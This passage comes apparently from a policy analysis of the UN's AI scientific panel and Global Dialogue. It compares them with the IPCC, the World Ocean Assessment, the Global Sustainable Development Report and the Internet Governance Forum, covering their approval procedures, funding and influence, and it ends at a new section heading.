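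Supporters of a slower schedule argue that scientists and officials in poorer countries need more time to publish research and review drafts. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, less than three years before the stocktake's technical phase closes. Supporters of the faster schedule reply that late reports would be much less useful. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction but that some concerns about inclusion were legitimate. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) noted that governments on both sides said they wanted developing countries to participate more.

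A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 narrowed the choice to four timetables, two ending in 2028 and two in 2029, but ended without a decision. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting counts this as the sixth failure in a row. Governments also left without a budget for 2027, because they had begun to oppose budgets that seemed to favour one timetable over another. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that IPCC scientists warned about the money and the delays in an open letter. Without an approved budget, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it already had.

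Governments agreed on a partial budget at an online meeting in early December. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor connections would make it hard for them to attend, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that the timetable will come up again in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April 2026 that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so the faster schedule has probably already failed.

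The features that gave the IPCC its influence also made this deadlock possible. Because decisions require consensus, a few governments can delay a schedule as easily as they can delay the wording of a report, and the stocktake gives them a reason to delay the schedule.

### The United States leaves

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and the climate convention. The order, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), calls membership of them "contrary to the interests of the United States". Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the organisations as "anti-American, useless, or wasteful", according to Axios' *Trump's UN climate exit will set back progress, advocates warn* (2026).

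The IPCC has no procedure for withdrawal, because any member of the UN or the WMO can take part. A government leaves by staying away, and the United States had already begun to do that. In March 2025 it missed a plenary for the first time. It nominated no authors for the current cycle and paid nothing in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal calculated that the United States had provided some $67 million, about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. It also counted 55 authors from US institutions in the current cycle. Other organisations nominated them, and philanthropists are paying some of their travel costs.

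Approval ties governments to the IPCC's summaries, and the absence of the United States weakens that tie. A future US negotiator could correctly say that the US government had not agreed to the new summaries. Other governments can still approve them, though, and the governments blocking the timetable are ones that still attend.

### IPBES as a copy of the model

In 2012 governments founded a biodiversity counterpart to the IPCC, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). As Oweke explains, governments help set its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. Its assessments take about three years, roughly half as long as an IPCC cycle. Another body can therefore copy the IPCC's procedure without taking seven years over each assessment.

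IPBES has had some influence too. The global biodiversity framework that governments agreed in Montreal in 2022 cites the 2019 IPBES assessment as evidence that nature is deteriorating. But IPBES had a treaty to serve from the start, because the biodiversity convention was already 20 years old when governments founded the panel. Its record therefore cannot show whether the IPCC's model works in a field without a treaty, such as AI. Trump's order also covers IPBES, so it is exposed to the same loss of American support as the IPCC.

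### Which of these mechanisms the AI Panel has

| What the IPCC has | Does the AI Panel have it? | Could the Panel acquire it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree the outline | No | In part, by asking governments for topics when its co-chairs appear before the Assembly |
| Governments nominate experts | In part: the Secretary-General draws up the list and the Assembly appoints | Only the Assembly could give governments more say |
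| Experts and governments review drafts | The founding resolution does not require it | Yes, through its own rules |
| Standard terms for uncertainty and a procedure for correcting errors | The founding resolution does not require them | Yes, through its own rules |
| Governments approve the summary | No | Only if the Assembly changes its terms |
| A treaty process asks for reports | No | Only if governments open a negotiation |
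| Reports come out repeatedly | Yes, every year | It already has this |

The Panel can adopt practices on its own that make its reports more trustworthy, but any measure that would commit governments to its findings depends on the governments themselves.

Some of the IPCC practices that the AI panel could adopt would be hard to fit into a year. Two IPCC-style reviews of eight weeks each would take up almost a third of the year, not counting the time needed to answer comments. A single shorter review, open to experts and governments together, would be more realistic. Governments that commented on a draft would at least have read it, although they would not have agreed to it.

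The UN's AI panel is probably handicapped more by having no treaty process than by having no line-by-line government approval of its reports. Approval is valuable mainly because governments later meet to negotiate and can hold one another to the text. If they approved an AI report but then had nothing to negotiate, they would take on the drawbacks of approval and gain little.

### The argument over government approval

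People who favour approval argue that governments ignore findings they have not endorsed. Hare makes a version of this argument. He calls IPCC reports the "formal science" of the Paris Agreement and warns that, if they come too late for the stocktake, "other sources of so-called science" will take their place.

The first stocktake suggests this overstates the case. According to De Pryck, governments also submitted the UN Environment Programme's yearly reports on emissions and adaptation, updates from the International Energy Agency and an analysis of climate finance by the charity Oxfam. None of these are approved line by line by governments. Governments evidently use unapproved research when it suits them, though they cannot easily hold a reluctant government to it.

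Opponents argue that approval would be too slow for AI. The IPCC's history only partly supports them. Its first cycle took 21 months, including setting up the organisation, and the approval session is a small part of any cycle. But even 21 months is a long time in AI, where companies release more capable models several times a year. A yearly report would have to be drafted, reviewed and approved within twelve months, and a single dispute like the one over the IPCC's timetable would make it late.

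A stronger objection is that approval would be too political. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that scientists can't reach a consensus amid the politics of AI summits. In 2023 US Vice President Kamala Harris told one summit that governments should address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity. In 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, told another that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Governments that far apart would have to agree on the wording of every line in an approval session.

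Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024, organise the consensus instead. That would bypass the diplomats, but AI companies help fund the conference and employ many of its attendees. Bommasani also attributes some of the IPCC's credibility to governments' role in choosing its experts and setting its scope. This is a reason to involve governments at the start of an assessment, even if they stay out of the final wording.

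The IPCC has a quicker product of this kind, the technical paper, which the climate convention's governments can request. Experts and governments review each paper in two rounds of at least four weeks each. Governments do not approve it, and a footnote can record views that the text leaves out. But technical papers may use only material from existing IPCC reports, so their authority comes from texts that governments have already accepted. The AI Panel's thematic briefs have no such texts to draw on.

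The Assembly could provide part of what is missing by accepting a Panel report in the IPCC's sense, which means agreeing that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced without reopening its wording. It could do this by majority vote, so no single government could block the report. But the governments that voted against it would not feel bound by the findings, and they might be the ones whose agreement mattered most.

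## Scientific assessments that UN summits created

At the end of 2015, the General Assembly approved the summary of a scientific report on the state of the oceans. It would have to do roughly the same to accept a report by the AI Panel. The approval did not make the report widely known. Three years later, *Beneath the Surface of the First World Ocean Assessment* (Fawkes and Cummins, 2019) found that only about half of the people surveyed, mostly researchers and officials, had heard of it.

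Governments called for the World Ocean Assessment at a UN summit, and the Global Sustainable Development Report came out of another summit ten years later. Both are therefore closer precedents for the Panel than the IPCC is.

### Thirteen years to a first ocean report

At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, governments agreed to "establish by 2004 a Regular Process" for assessing the marine environment, as quoted in the United Nations' *Background and mandate for the Group of Experts*. Governments and experts work together under the Regular Process, which produces a report called the World Ocean Assessment. Governments wanted the report to inform their decisions without recommending any.

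Governments missed their deadline for setting up the assessment by five years. The Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2002, and the UN Secretary-General's *A regular process for the global reporting and assessment* (2003) proposed preparatory steps. But in 2005 the Assembly decided that experts should first study how earlier assessments had worked. The experts reviewed nearly 1,200 assessments, and the Assembly approved a framework only after they reported in 2009.

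Simcock, Ajawin and colleagues give the rest of the timetable in *Mandate, Information Sources and Method of Work*, a chapter of the first assessment. The Assembly allowed three years to agree on what to cover and two to write the assessment. The experts received nearly 5,000 comments on their draft in March 2015 and had the chapters ready by mid-July.

Only governments chose the experts. Each of the UN's five regional groups could appoint five people to the Group of Experts, which was responsible for the whole report. One region appointed only two, which left the group with 22 members. Governments also nominated about 600 people to a larger pool that was supposed to supply writers and reviewers. The nominations went through diplomatic missions in New York and then through regional groups whose chairs changed every month.

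The group's coordinators, Lorna Inniss and Alan Simcock, described the results in letters published in the UN General Assembly's *Report on the work of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (2015). One mission put a large batch of nominations in a cupboard and forgot about them. On one subject, the organisers wrote to 83 experts in the pool who had said they were interested. Only 22 replied, and six of those were willing to write.

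The assessment was very short of money. The UN's Division for Ocean Affairs and the Law of the Sea served as the secretariat but received no extra staff for the work. A voluntary trust fund was meant to cover other costs. Early estimates put the cost of the assessment at $20 million to $28 million, but people involved told Fawkes and Cummins that the fund had raised about $300,000.

The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because governments also hosted eight regional workshops and many paid for their own experts to travel. Even so, the fund could pay only for experts from developing countries to attend meetings. The organisers couldn't bring writing teams together or buy data from commercial databases, and the UN translated only the summary. Inniss and Simcock wrote that the lack of committed money led many people they approached to think the exercise wasn't serious.

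The AI Panel works on nearly the same financial terms, but its single open call avoids the trouble with nominations.

### Approved by governments but little used

A working group open to every member state oversaw the ocean assessment. Representatives of 51 member states considered the finished report at a four-day meeting in September 2015 and recommended that the Assembly approve its summary. The Assembly approved it, according to the United Nations' *First Cycle of the Regular Process*.

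Governments also controlled what the experts could write about. Fawkes and Cummins interviewed 17 specialists, seven of whom had taken part in the process. One said governments had wanted "a factual encyclopedia" and had explicitly ruled out discussing what the trends meant for policy. Interviewees attributed this to mistrust between governments, which were worried about maritime borders, their economies and coming negotiations on the high seas. The printed report had 973 pages and 55 chapters. The summary had to be an Assembly document, so it contained no graphics.

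Of the 96 people who gave usable answers to the survey, 16 said they had used the assessment in developing policy. But respondents and interviewees struggled to name a policy that had resulted from it. One interviewee said that ministers and senior officials responsible for the oceans would ask what the assessment was. The researchers had sent about 2,500 emails, largely through ocean networks, and some of those who replied had helped write the assessment. Officials in general were therefore probably less aware of it than the respondents were.

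The best evidence of influence concerns a treaty, now in force, to protect marine life in the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. One interviewee argued that without the assessment, governments could not have given the treaty's preparatory committee its task, and the committee could not have written a clear negotiating mandate. The first claim is doubtful because the Assembly set up the committee in June 2015, when the experts were still revising their chapters, although governments had already seen a draft. The second is more plausible, since the committee worked through 2016 and 2017. In 2017 the experts also wrote a short technical paper on high-seas biodiversity at the Assembly's request.

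The second assessment came out in 2021. The Assembly approved the third in late December 2025, according to *UN approves the 3rd Global Ocean Assessment* by MARE, a Portuguese marine research centre. More than 600 scientists contributed to it, and the UN launched it in June 2026, according to IISD's *UN Assessment Presents Latest Science for Healthy, Resilient Ocean*.

Low use has remained a problem with later editions. According to *Delivering scientific evidence for global policy and management to ensure ocean sustainability* (Evans, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), the secretariat surveyed people attending workshops for the third assessment and found that many knew of the first two but few made much use of them. Participants found the reports hard to search and short of regional information. This evidence is fairly strong because the respondents were already involved with the assessment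 and Evans and colleagues help produce it, so both groups are unlikely to have understated its use. Evans and colleagues also acknowledge that the Regular Process has no clear way of tracking whether its findings reach policy.

### A report every four years on the development goals

The Global Sustainable Development Report began at the Rio+20 summit in 2012, where governments called for a report that would bring science closer to policymaking. Annual editions appeared from 2014 to 2016. In July 2016 governments agreed on the present arrangement at the High-level Political Forum, a yearly UN meeting that reviews progress towards the 17 Sustainable Development Goals. They decided that a 15-member Independent Group of Scientists would write one report every four years.

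Governments nominate candidates and the Secretary-General appoints the group, according to UN DESA (2020), the UN's economic and social department. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, named the first group of 15 in December 2016, IISD (2016) reported. They launched their report on 24 September 2019. A second group reported in 2023, and a third is due to report in September 2027.

Of the two precedents, the group of sustainability scientists looks more like the AI Panel. In both, the Secretary-General selects individual experts, no government has a seat, and the experts report to a scheduled UN meeting. But the sustainability scientists are expected to offer recommendations, which the AI Panel may not do.

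The scientists also had more support than the ocean experts. UN DESA led a team from six organisations, including the World Bank, to assist them. For the 2019 report, they met in New York, held workshops in Helsinki and Washington, and consulted people in several regions.

Governments may comment on the report but do not approve it. IISD (2019) reports that they received a draft on 17 May 2019 and that the scientists planned to start working through their comments on 5 June. A review of under three weeks would fit the AI Panel's yearly schedule, though it would give small delegations little time to respond.

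Most of the known uses of the report are within the UN. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Appoints 15 Scientists to Prepare 2023 GSDR* notes that organisers arranged the 2020 forum around the report's six "entry points", such as food systems and energy. The United Nations' *Global Sustainable Development Report (GSDR) 2027* credits the report with informing six "transitions" that UN agencies now promote, including one on digital connectivity. The report has therefore affected how UN officials organise meetings and programmes, which is a much weaker influence than changing what governments agree to do.

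Espey and Casarin (2024), in *Strengthening Science Advisory Processes within the UN General Assembly*, doubt that a report every four years allows regular exchange between scientists and governments. They also note that the report has no clear mandate beyond 2030, the target date for the goals. The 2027 edition will be the last before then.

In early 2026 the UN asked for suggestions on how to make the report more useful. It received 347 usable responses from 78 countries, which *Open Call Summary Report* (Vita, Hotter and Beckmann, 2026) summarises. Respondents wanted practical toolkits, plainer language and an interactive online version. Non-governmental organisations sent 43 percent of the responses, so the results are a poor guide to what ministries want.

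### How the delays compare

| Report | Summit promise | Decision on its form | First report | From promise to report | From decision to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Ocean Assessment | September 2002 | 2009 | September 2015 | 13 years | About 6 years |
| Global Sustainable Development Report | June 2012 | July 2016 | September 2019 | 7 years 3 months | 3 years 2 months |
| AI Panel's report | September 2024 | August 2025 | July 2026 | 1 year 10 months | 11 months |

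The table lists the 2019 sustainability report as the first because the independent scientists did not write the earlier editions. Counting from the 2014 edition would shorten the delay after the summit to about two years.

Governments spent more than half of each long delay settling who would write the report and how. This took about seven years for the oceans report and four for the sustainability report, but only eleven months for the AI Panel. The Panel has therefore already avoided its predecessors' most obvious failing.

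The AI experts also had much less time. They delivered their first report about five months after the Assembly appointed them, whereas the first group of sustainability scientists had two years and nine months. A quick report is more likely to be current when governments read it, but lateness alone does not explain why the ocean and sustainability reports were ignored, because both series have continued for years and governments still make little use of them.

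### Why these reports drew less attention than the IPCC's

Lack of money hurt the ocean assessment. The IPCC has received about $220 million in voluntary contributions since 1988, or roughly $6 million a year, judging by Carbon Brief's figures on American funding. The ocean trust fund had $300,000 for a five-year cycle, or $60,000 a year. The organisers could hardly promote the report with so little, and in May 2015 Inniss and Simcock wrote that they still had no means of communicating the results to governments or the public.

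But money can't be the whole explanation. The sustainability scientists had staff from six organisations and could meet in person, but their report has not had much effect on governments either. The organisers of the ocean assessment have since doubled the number of rounds of regional workshops, yet people who attended them still reported little use of the first two editions.

The ocean assessment is also strong evidence that government approval does not by itself make a report influential. Governments appointed the experts, set the outline, commented on the draft and approved the summary, but then made little use of the finished report.

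How governments approve an assessment may matter, however. Preparing for an IPCC session makes governments study the science. The ocean working group drew mostly legal and political staff from missions in New York, and few countries sent ocean experts. The Assembly also turned down a proposal for contact points in each country, although the Regular Process has them now. Diplomats could therefore approve the summary even if their ministries at home had not studied it.

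If the Assembly voted to accept one of the AI Panel's reports, the vote would probably resemble the approval of the ocean assessment more than an IPCC session. Governments would have adopted the findings, which is half of the test for an IPCC-like outcome. The ocean case suggests that adoption is easy to get and means little unless a negotiation follows.

The evidence better fits the explanation that the assessment does not serve a treaty process. Many treaties cover the oceans, and survey respondents named the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and fishing agreements far more often than the assessment when asked what influenced ocean policy. But the governments that meet under those treaties do not commission the assessment, which experts carry out only when the General Assembly asks. The assessment came closest to influencing a treaty when governments preparing for negotiations about the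 high seas needed an account of the science.

The sustainability report has intended users and a deadline, because governments hold a summit on the goals every four years. At that summit they adopt a political declaration, and each country decides whether to submit a review of its progress. No government has to change its plans because of a finding in the report. Having intended users therefore seems to help mainly when they have a decision to make that depends on the science.

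Breadth is another possible explanation. The ocean assessment covers everything from fisheries to shipping, and the sustainability report has to address 17 goals. An official with a narrower problem can often find better advice elsewhere. At the 2015 meeting, delegates observed that the North Atlantic and Arctic already had more sophisticated scientific advice of their own. The AI Panel's yearly report has a similarly broad remit, but the Panel can answer narrower questions in its thematic briefs.

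Both reports are broad and neither serves a treaty negotiation, so the two cases can't show which of these features matters more. The high-seas episode suggests that the lack of a negotiation does, but the evidence comes largely from one interviewee.

### How far two cases can support a prediction

Neither report has come close to the IPCC's influence, but two failures are weak evidence about how often such reports succeed. If half of all summit-created assessments became influential, two chosen at random would both fail a quarter of the time. Even if three-quarters became influential, both would fail one time in sixteen.

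These two assessments are also not a random sample, since both deal with the environment and development. AI attracts far more public attention and commercial interest than ocean governance, so the Panel may find readers more easily, but wealthy governments and companies also have more reason to fight over what it writes.

The two cases are more informative about survival, though too few to give a reliable rate. Both series reached a third round despite modest use, and the ocean assessment did so after a first cycle with almost no money. Governments apparently find it easier to keep welcoming a report than to close the body that writes it. If the AI Panel follows the same course, it will keep reporting to meetings where governments thank the experts but negotiate nothing, which is close to the IGF-like outcome. But the sustainability report will not face its main test of survival until 2030.

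The cases are most useful for showing how particular arrangements work in practice. Even one example shows that approval by the Assembly doesn't guarantee that governments will use a report. The ocean experts' letters also suggest two early warning signs to watch for if the AI Panel's funding falls short. Long before anyone proposed closing the Regular Process, volunteers had stopped answering messages and the organisers could not schedule meetings far enough ahead for experts to attend.

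## Twenty years of the Internet Governance Forum

Like the ocean assessment, the IGF has relied on small donations, but it has met every year since 2006, and the General Assembly made it permanent in December 2025. It is the closest precedent for the Dialogue, because governments promised each one at a summit and neither can make binding decisions.

### The dispute over control of internet names

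When someone types a web address, their computer uses the domain name system to turn the name into a number. The system depends on a master list of endings such as .org and .fr. In the early 2000s a Californian nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), managed this list under contract to the US Department of Commerce. The department had to approve every change, so in principle the US government could interfere with any country's domain.

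Brazil, China and other developing countries objected to this at the World Summit on the Information Society and wanted governments to share control. The United States refused. Most internet companies and engineers took its side because they feared that governments would slow the network down or censor it. At the summit's first meeting, in Geneva in 2003, participants struggled even to define internet governance, according to IGF's *About the Internet Governance Forum*. They asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group, which reported in 2005. Its members agreed on a definition and recommended a forum for discussion, but proposed four different models for overseeing the naming system.

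The European Union then proposed a larger role for governments, which left the United States with few allies. American officials still refused to give up control, and no one could force them to. Governments reached a deal just before the second meeting opened in Tunis that November. The United States kept its role, and its critics got the IGF, where they could raise the subject every year. They also got a promise of "enhanced cooperation" between governments, which the summit text left vague.

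Both sides could accept a forum without powers because it left their dispute unsettled. The United States and ICANN could take part without risking their control of the naming system. Companies, engineers and campaigners gained an equal place beside governments, which UN meetings rarely give them. The naming system became a main theme in Rio de Janeiro in 2007, though it had not been one in Athens the year before.

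In October 2016 the United States let its contract with ICANN expire and stopped approving changes to the list. This ended the dispute that had led to the forum's creation, but the forum continued.

### From a five-year trial to a permanent forum

The Assembly renewed the forum for longer each time, although donations grew slowly. The table uses IGF's *Status of donors contributions 2006-2022*, which runs to February 2026 despite its title. The figures exclude a row for Meta that appears to repeat Facebook's donations.

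| Period | Length of mandate | Donations to the main trust fund | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | Five years | $3.8 million | $0.76 million |
| 2011–2015 | Five years | $4.3 million | $0.87 million |
| 2016–2025 | Ten years | $11.6 million | $1.16 million |
| From 2026 | Permanent | $1.2 million by early February 2026 | Too early to say |

Governments made the forum permanent in resolution 80/173, the outcome of a twenty-year review of the information society summit. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports that they adopted the resolution by consensus despite substantive disagreements, and that the next review is due in 2035. The UN General Assembly left the secretariat in the UN's economic and social department and promised it "appropriate staffing and resources", without naming a sum. The forum must report every year to a UN commission on how it is improving its methods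 and widening participation.

Negotiators argued until late in the talks about whether to add a segment for governments. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that the EU and others wanted to protect the forum's openness, while G77 members complained that governments and companies in richer countries were increasingly making decisions that affected them. The compromise was a dialogue among governments that everyone else may join.

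In April 2026 the UN's economic and social department invited experts and officials to discuss how to carry out the resolution. IGF's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026) records that participants preferred adapting the ministerial sessions that host countries already organise to creating a separate track. If the secretariat follows this advice, governments will have a more regular place at the IGF but will still not negotiate there.

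Becoming permanent has helped the forum's finances less. In June 2025 Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, argued that money from the regular UN budget would bring stability, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #222 IGF Support Association* (2025). Participants at the April 2026 meeting expected such money to cover only part of the costs and donors to keep paying for most staff, premises and activities.

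The forum became permanent as the UN was cutting its budget. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the UN's regular budget for 2026 is $270 million smaller than the year before, with almost 19 percent fewer posts. An opinion article, CircleID's *The First Casualty*, argues that budget cuts before the December 2026 meeting in Nairobi have made the forum less accessible to people with disabilities. The Dialogue could likewise be left short of money if it is made permanent in 2027.

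### A few donors and a small staff

The forum's spending has usually been far below what its organisers planned. They budgeted for about $2.8 million a year from 2017 to 2025, including $1.8 million for staff. BTW Media's *The IGF funding ledger and the shape of the programme* gives actual spending of about $0.9 million in 2017, $0.8 million in the pandemic year of 2020 and $1.1 million in 2023. Spending reached $1.9 million in 2025, including $1.17 million for staff. That year the secretariat could support only four of the working groups that participants wanted to run between meetings.

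Annual income has also been erratic. Donations fell from $949,000 in 2010 to $191,000 in 2011, then rose to $1.25 million in 2012. Some donors had probably paid late, since Finland and the European Commission gave nothing in 2011 but gave again in 2012. The forum still met in 2011. The secretariat now tries to keep at least $1 million in reserve, enough for roughly a year's work.

Finland is the largest donor, with $2.7 million over two decades, followed by the European Commission. Only 13 national governments appear in the IGF donor table. The United States gave $350,000 in 2013. IP-Watch's *US State Dept Donates US$350K To UN-Led Internet Governance Forum* (2013) described this as a one-time gift to a "perennially cash-strapped" forum. The United States gave the same amount in 2014 and has given nothing since.

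Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook have together given $650,000 in twenty years, less than a quarter of Finland's total. Technology companies may have given more through two Californian foundations, which pass on other people's donations and have contributed $1.2 million. Even if all of that money came from large technology firms, their total support would be small for companies of their size.

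ICANN, the organisation at the centre of the original dispute, is now the third-largest donor. In May 2026 its board approved another $1 million, as a one-time gift, to support the permanent forum (CADE, *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum*). According to BTW Media, the board wanted all of it spent on the secretariat's operations and none on a proposed advocacy role that ICANN considered outside its mission.

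ICANN published these conditions, and there is no evidence that it bought any influence over what participants say. But a gift of that size, roughly equal to the forum's average yearly income, gives a donor considerable influence over what the staff can do. The same could happen to the Dialogue, which may accept money from AI companies.

The trust fund accounts don't include what host governments spend on the annual meetings. Eighteen countries hosted the 19 in-person meetings from 2006 to 2025, so more governments have paid for a meeting than have given to the fund. Hosting brings prestige and visitors, which may make it easier to justify at home than a contribution to salaries in Geneva. But relying on hosts means the forum needs a new volunteer every year. One suggestion at the April 2026 meeting was to use a UN regional headquarters when no country volunteers.

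### Whether the forum is a talking shop

Critics call the IGF a talking shop that senior officials and large companies can ignore. Official reviewers have made milder versions of this complaint for years. In 2012 a UN working group on improving the forum asked for documents setting out where participants agreed and disagreed. In 2017 the IGF began publishing short "Messages" from its meetings.

In 2019, the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation was still concerned that the forum's discussions led to too little action and that too few governments and businesses took part. One of its three proposals was an "IGF Plus", with a unit to develop policy ideas and a help desk for governments. By 2025 the forum had a panel of senior figures to promote its work, but governments were still asking for wider participation.

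After twenty years, the forum still had no settled way to show what it had achieved. The participants in the April 2026 meeting included people from past and future host countries, governments, companies and civil society. They had little reason to criticize the forum, but they recommended that it develop ways to measure its effectiveness and produce outputs more useful to policymakers.

*Beyond Permanence*, a paper on the forum's future, also treats measuring impact as unfinished work, and it favours keeping the forum free of negotiation. Impact is hard to measure without negotiated texts. When governments negotiate a text, observers can at least check whether they later comply with it. But if an official picks up an idea in a workshop and uses it two years later, there may be no record of where it came from.

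The size of the annual meeting is a poor guide to its influence. Thousands of people attend, and IGF (2026) lists 359 sessions in 14 rooms over five days in Nairobi. Many people evidently find the forum worth their time, but a participant can fill a week without meeting anyone who makes policy. In 2025, donors helped 202 people from poorer countries and economies in transition take part in the forum's activities, 130 of them at the annual meeting.

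The IGF's defenders find their best evidence in the spread of national, regional and youth forums. The IGF recognised 178 of them in February 2026, and they exist in most UN member states. Local organisers set them up and mostly raise their own money. The IGF Support Association, a charity that helps them, has provided $601,000 since it began in 2014 and supported 25 initiatives in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025*.

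People were therefore willing to copy the format at their own expense, which is better evidence of its value than anything the forum publishes about itself. Masango and Chan (2026) argue in *Global commitments, local action* that global agreements matter only if people in each country debate them and adapt them to local conditions. Masango runs the IGF secretariat, so he has an interest in this view, but in many countries regulators and campaigners would have nowhere to meet without the local forums.

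Defenders also credit the forum with giving people a shared vocabulary. This claim is weaker, because the definition of internet governance that governments reaffirmed in 2025 came from a working group that reported before the forum existed. The IGF has probably done more to make such terms familiar than to invent them.

Ideas from the forum have plausibly influenced policy elsewhere, though this is hard to prove. For example, its working groups have compared ways to deal with spam and to set up exchange points where local networks connect. But when people from the same circles have wanted to agree on a text, they have tended to do so outside the forum. In April 2024 participants at NETmundial+10, a separate meeting in São Paulo, endorsed guidelines for reaching consensus among governments, companies and civil society. Governments took note of those guidelines in the 2025 review.

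### How enhanced cooperation failed

Enhanced cooperation, the other half of the Tunis compromise, fared much worse. It was meant to let governments deal with international internet policy on an equal footing, without interfering in daily technical work. Diplomats could agree on the phrase at the summit because each side could read it as it wished. Some developing countries expected a new UN body. The United States and its allies replied that cooperation was already happening in existing organisations and did not need a new one.

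In 2011 India proposed a UN committee of 50 governments to take charge of internet policy. The proposal failed, and the General Assembly asked for a working group to study how to carry out the promise of enhanced cooperation. That group, which included companies, civil society and engineers as well as governments, ended in 2014 without agreed recommendations. In 2015 the Assembly asked for a second group, which also ended without agreement in early 2018. Both groups had been asked for consensus on how to put enhanced cooperation into practice, but their members did not agree on what it was.

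In the 2025 review, twenty years after Tunis, governments recalled the second group's work and reaffirmed the provisions on enhanced cooperation. They did not set up a third group, and they still had not decided what enhanced cooperation required.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue face a similar risk with "common understandings", another vague term governments settled on after failing to agree on something firmer.

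The comparison is partly encouraging, because the same governments did reach consensus on long texts about the internet at the 2015 and 2025 reviews. Those reviews had a fixed deadline, and governments could repeat language from earlier agreements when they disagreed, whereas the working groups had to recommend something new.

This suggests that the Dialogue's co-chairs will probably get an agreement if they stay close to what governments already accepted in the Global Digital Compact, though such a cautious text might not change what any government does. They are much less likely to get agreement on a new institution or on binding limits on AI companies.

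### How the Dialogue differs from the IGF

The Dialogue's designers changed several features that people have criticised in the IGF. Most of the table's details about the first Dialogue come from *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

| Feature | IGF | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a week | At most two days |
| Who plans the programme | A 40-member advisory group from governments, companies, civil society and technical bodies | Two co-chairs, both diplomats at the first meeting |
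| Programme | Hundreds of sessions, many of which participants propose | Plenary sessions on four themes at the first meeting |
| Place of governments | One group among several, with a government dialogue to come | A high-level segment from the start |
| Scientific input | No regular report | The Panel's yearly report |
| Written result | A chair's summary and "Messages" | A co-chairs' summary, with common understandings to follow |
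| Work between meetings | 32 volunteer coalitions and four policy networks | Six months of consultations before the first meeting |
| Venue | A host country | Beside another UN meeting |
| Next scheduled review | 2035 | 2027 |

The stronger government segment addresses the IGF's difficulty in attracting senior officials. Ministers are more likely to come to a meeting where they have a reserved place and other ministers will hear them. But speeches quickly use up a short meeting. If each of the 163 delegations in Geneva had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken more than eight of the twelve hours available in two ordinary UN working days.

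A two-day meeting also leaves little room for the workshops where IGF participants get to know one another. Many people who run national forums met through the IGF's working groups and annual meetings. The Dialogue's consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions, but written comments do not bring people together as workshops and meetings do.

The Panel's report gives the Dialogue a common account of the evidence to discuss, which the IGF has always lacked. This could keep each delegation from bringing its own subject. But the Global Sustainable Development Report has the same role at another UN forum and has had little effect on governments' decisions. The Panel's report will help most if the co-chairs pick out findings that governments disagree about how to act on, and ask those governments to respond.

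Because the Dialogue meets beside another UN event, it does not need to find a host and probably costs less, which gives it a better chance of continuing through a budget crisis. Officials can also attend without making a special trip, so high turnout is weaker evidence of commitment than it would be at the IGF.

### Which lessons apply to AI

The IGF shows that an open UN meeting can last for decades without producing decisions if it is cheap and does not threaten any major power. The Dialogue is also cheap. But its common understandings, the feature most likely to make it more influential, could also make it less secure, because governments that dislike them will have a reason to weaken or close it. Governments have seldom had such a reason with the IGF.

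The funding pattern will probably carry over to AI as well. Most governments welcome an open forum but do not pay for its staff. A secretariat that depends on donations is likely to rely on a few European governments, some foundations and whichever companies see an advantage in contributing.

Other parts of the IGF's history are harder to repeat. ICANN, the Internet Society and its foundation, and an association of the registries that hand out internet addresses have supplied about a fifth of all donations. These organisations earn money from domain names and internet addresses, and they had a strong interest in showing that governments did not need to take over their work. Rival companies, rather than a comparable group of nonprofits, run the basic infrastructure of AI, and the Dialogue discusses these companies' products.

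The dispute over domain names also concerned a single list supervised by one government, the United States, which could largely end the dispute by giving up that role. Control over AI is spread across chips, data centres, models and the laws of many countries, so no single concession could remove the main source of disagreement. The Dialogue may therefore face new disputes every year, which would keep it relevant but make agreement harder.

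The IGF also began with little competition as an open global meeting on its subject, while the Dialogue competes with other meetings on AI, including the IGF itself. One of the IGF's four policy networks for 2026 is on AI, according to CADE's *IGF 2026 preparations begin as MAG approves four policy networks*. IGF minutes from spring 2026 record a plan for that network to consider sending its views to the Dialogue. Civil society groups have asked the Dialogue's co-chairs to consult people at the IGF, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

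The two meetings could easily divide the work, with the IGF gathering views and the Dialogue presenting them to governments. But participants in the April 2026 meeting also suggested that the IGF help the UN merge overlapping discussions. If governments look for savings at the 2027 review, they could merge the Dialogue into the IGF, which is permanent. The G77, which wanted governments to have a larger role in the AI bodies, would probably resist moving the discussion to a forum where governments have no special standing.

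## How often international bodies survive, fade or get replaced

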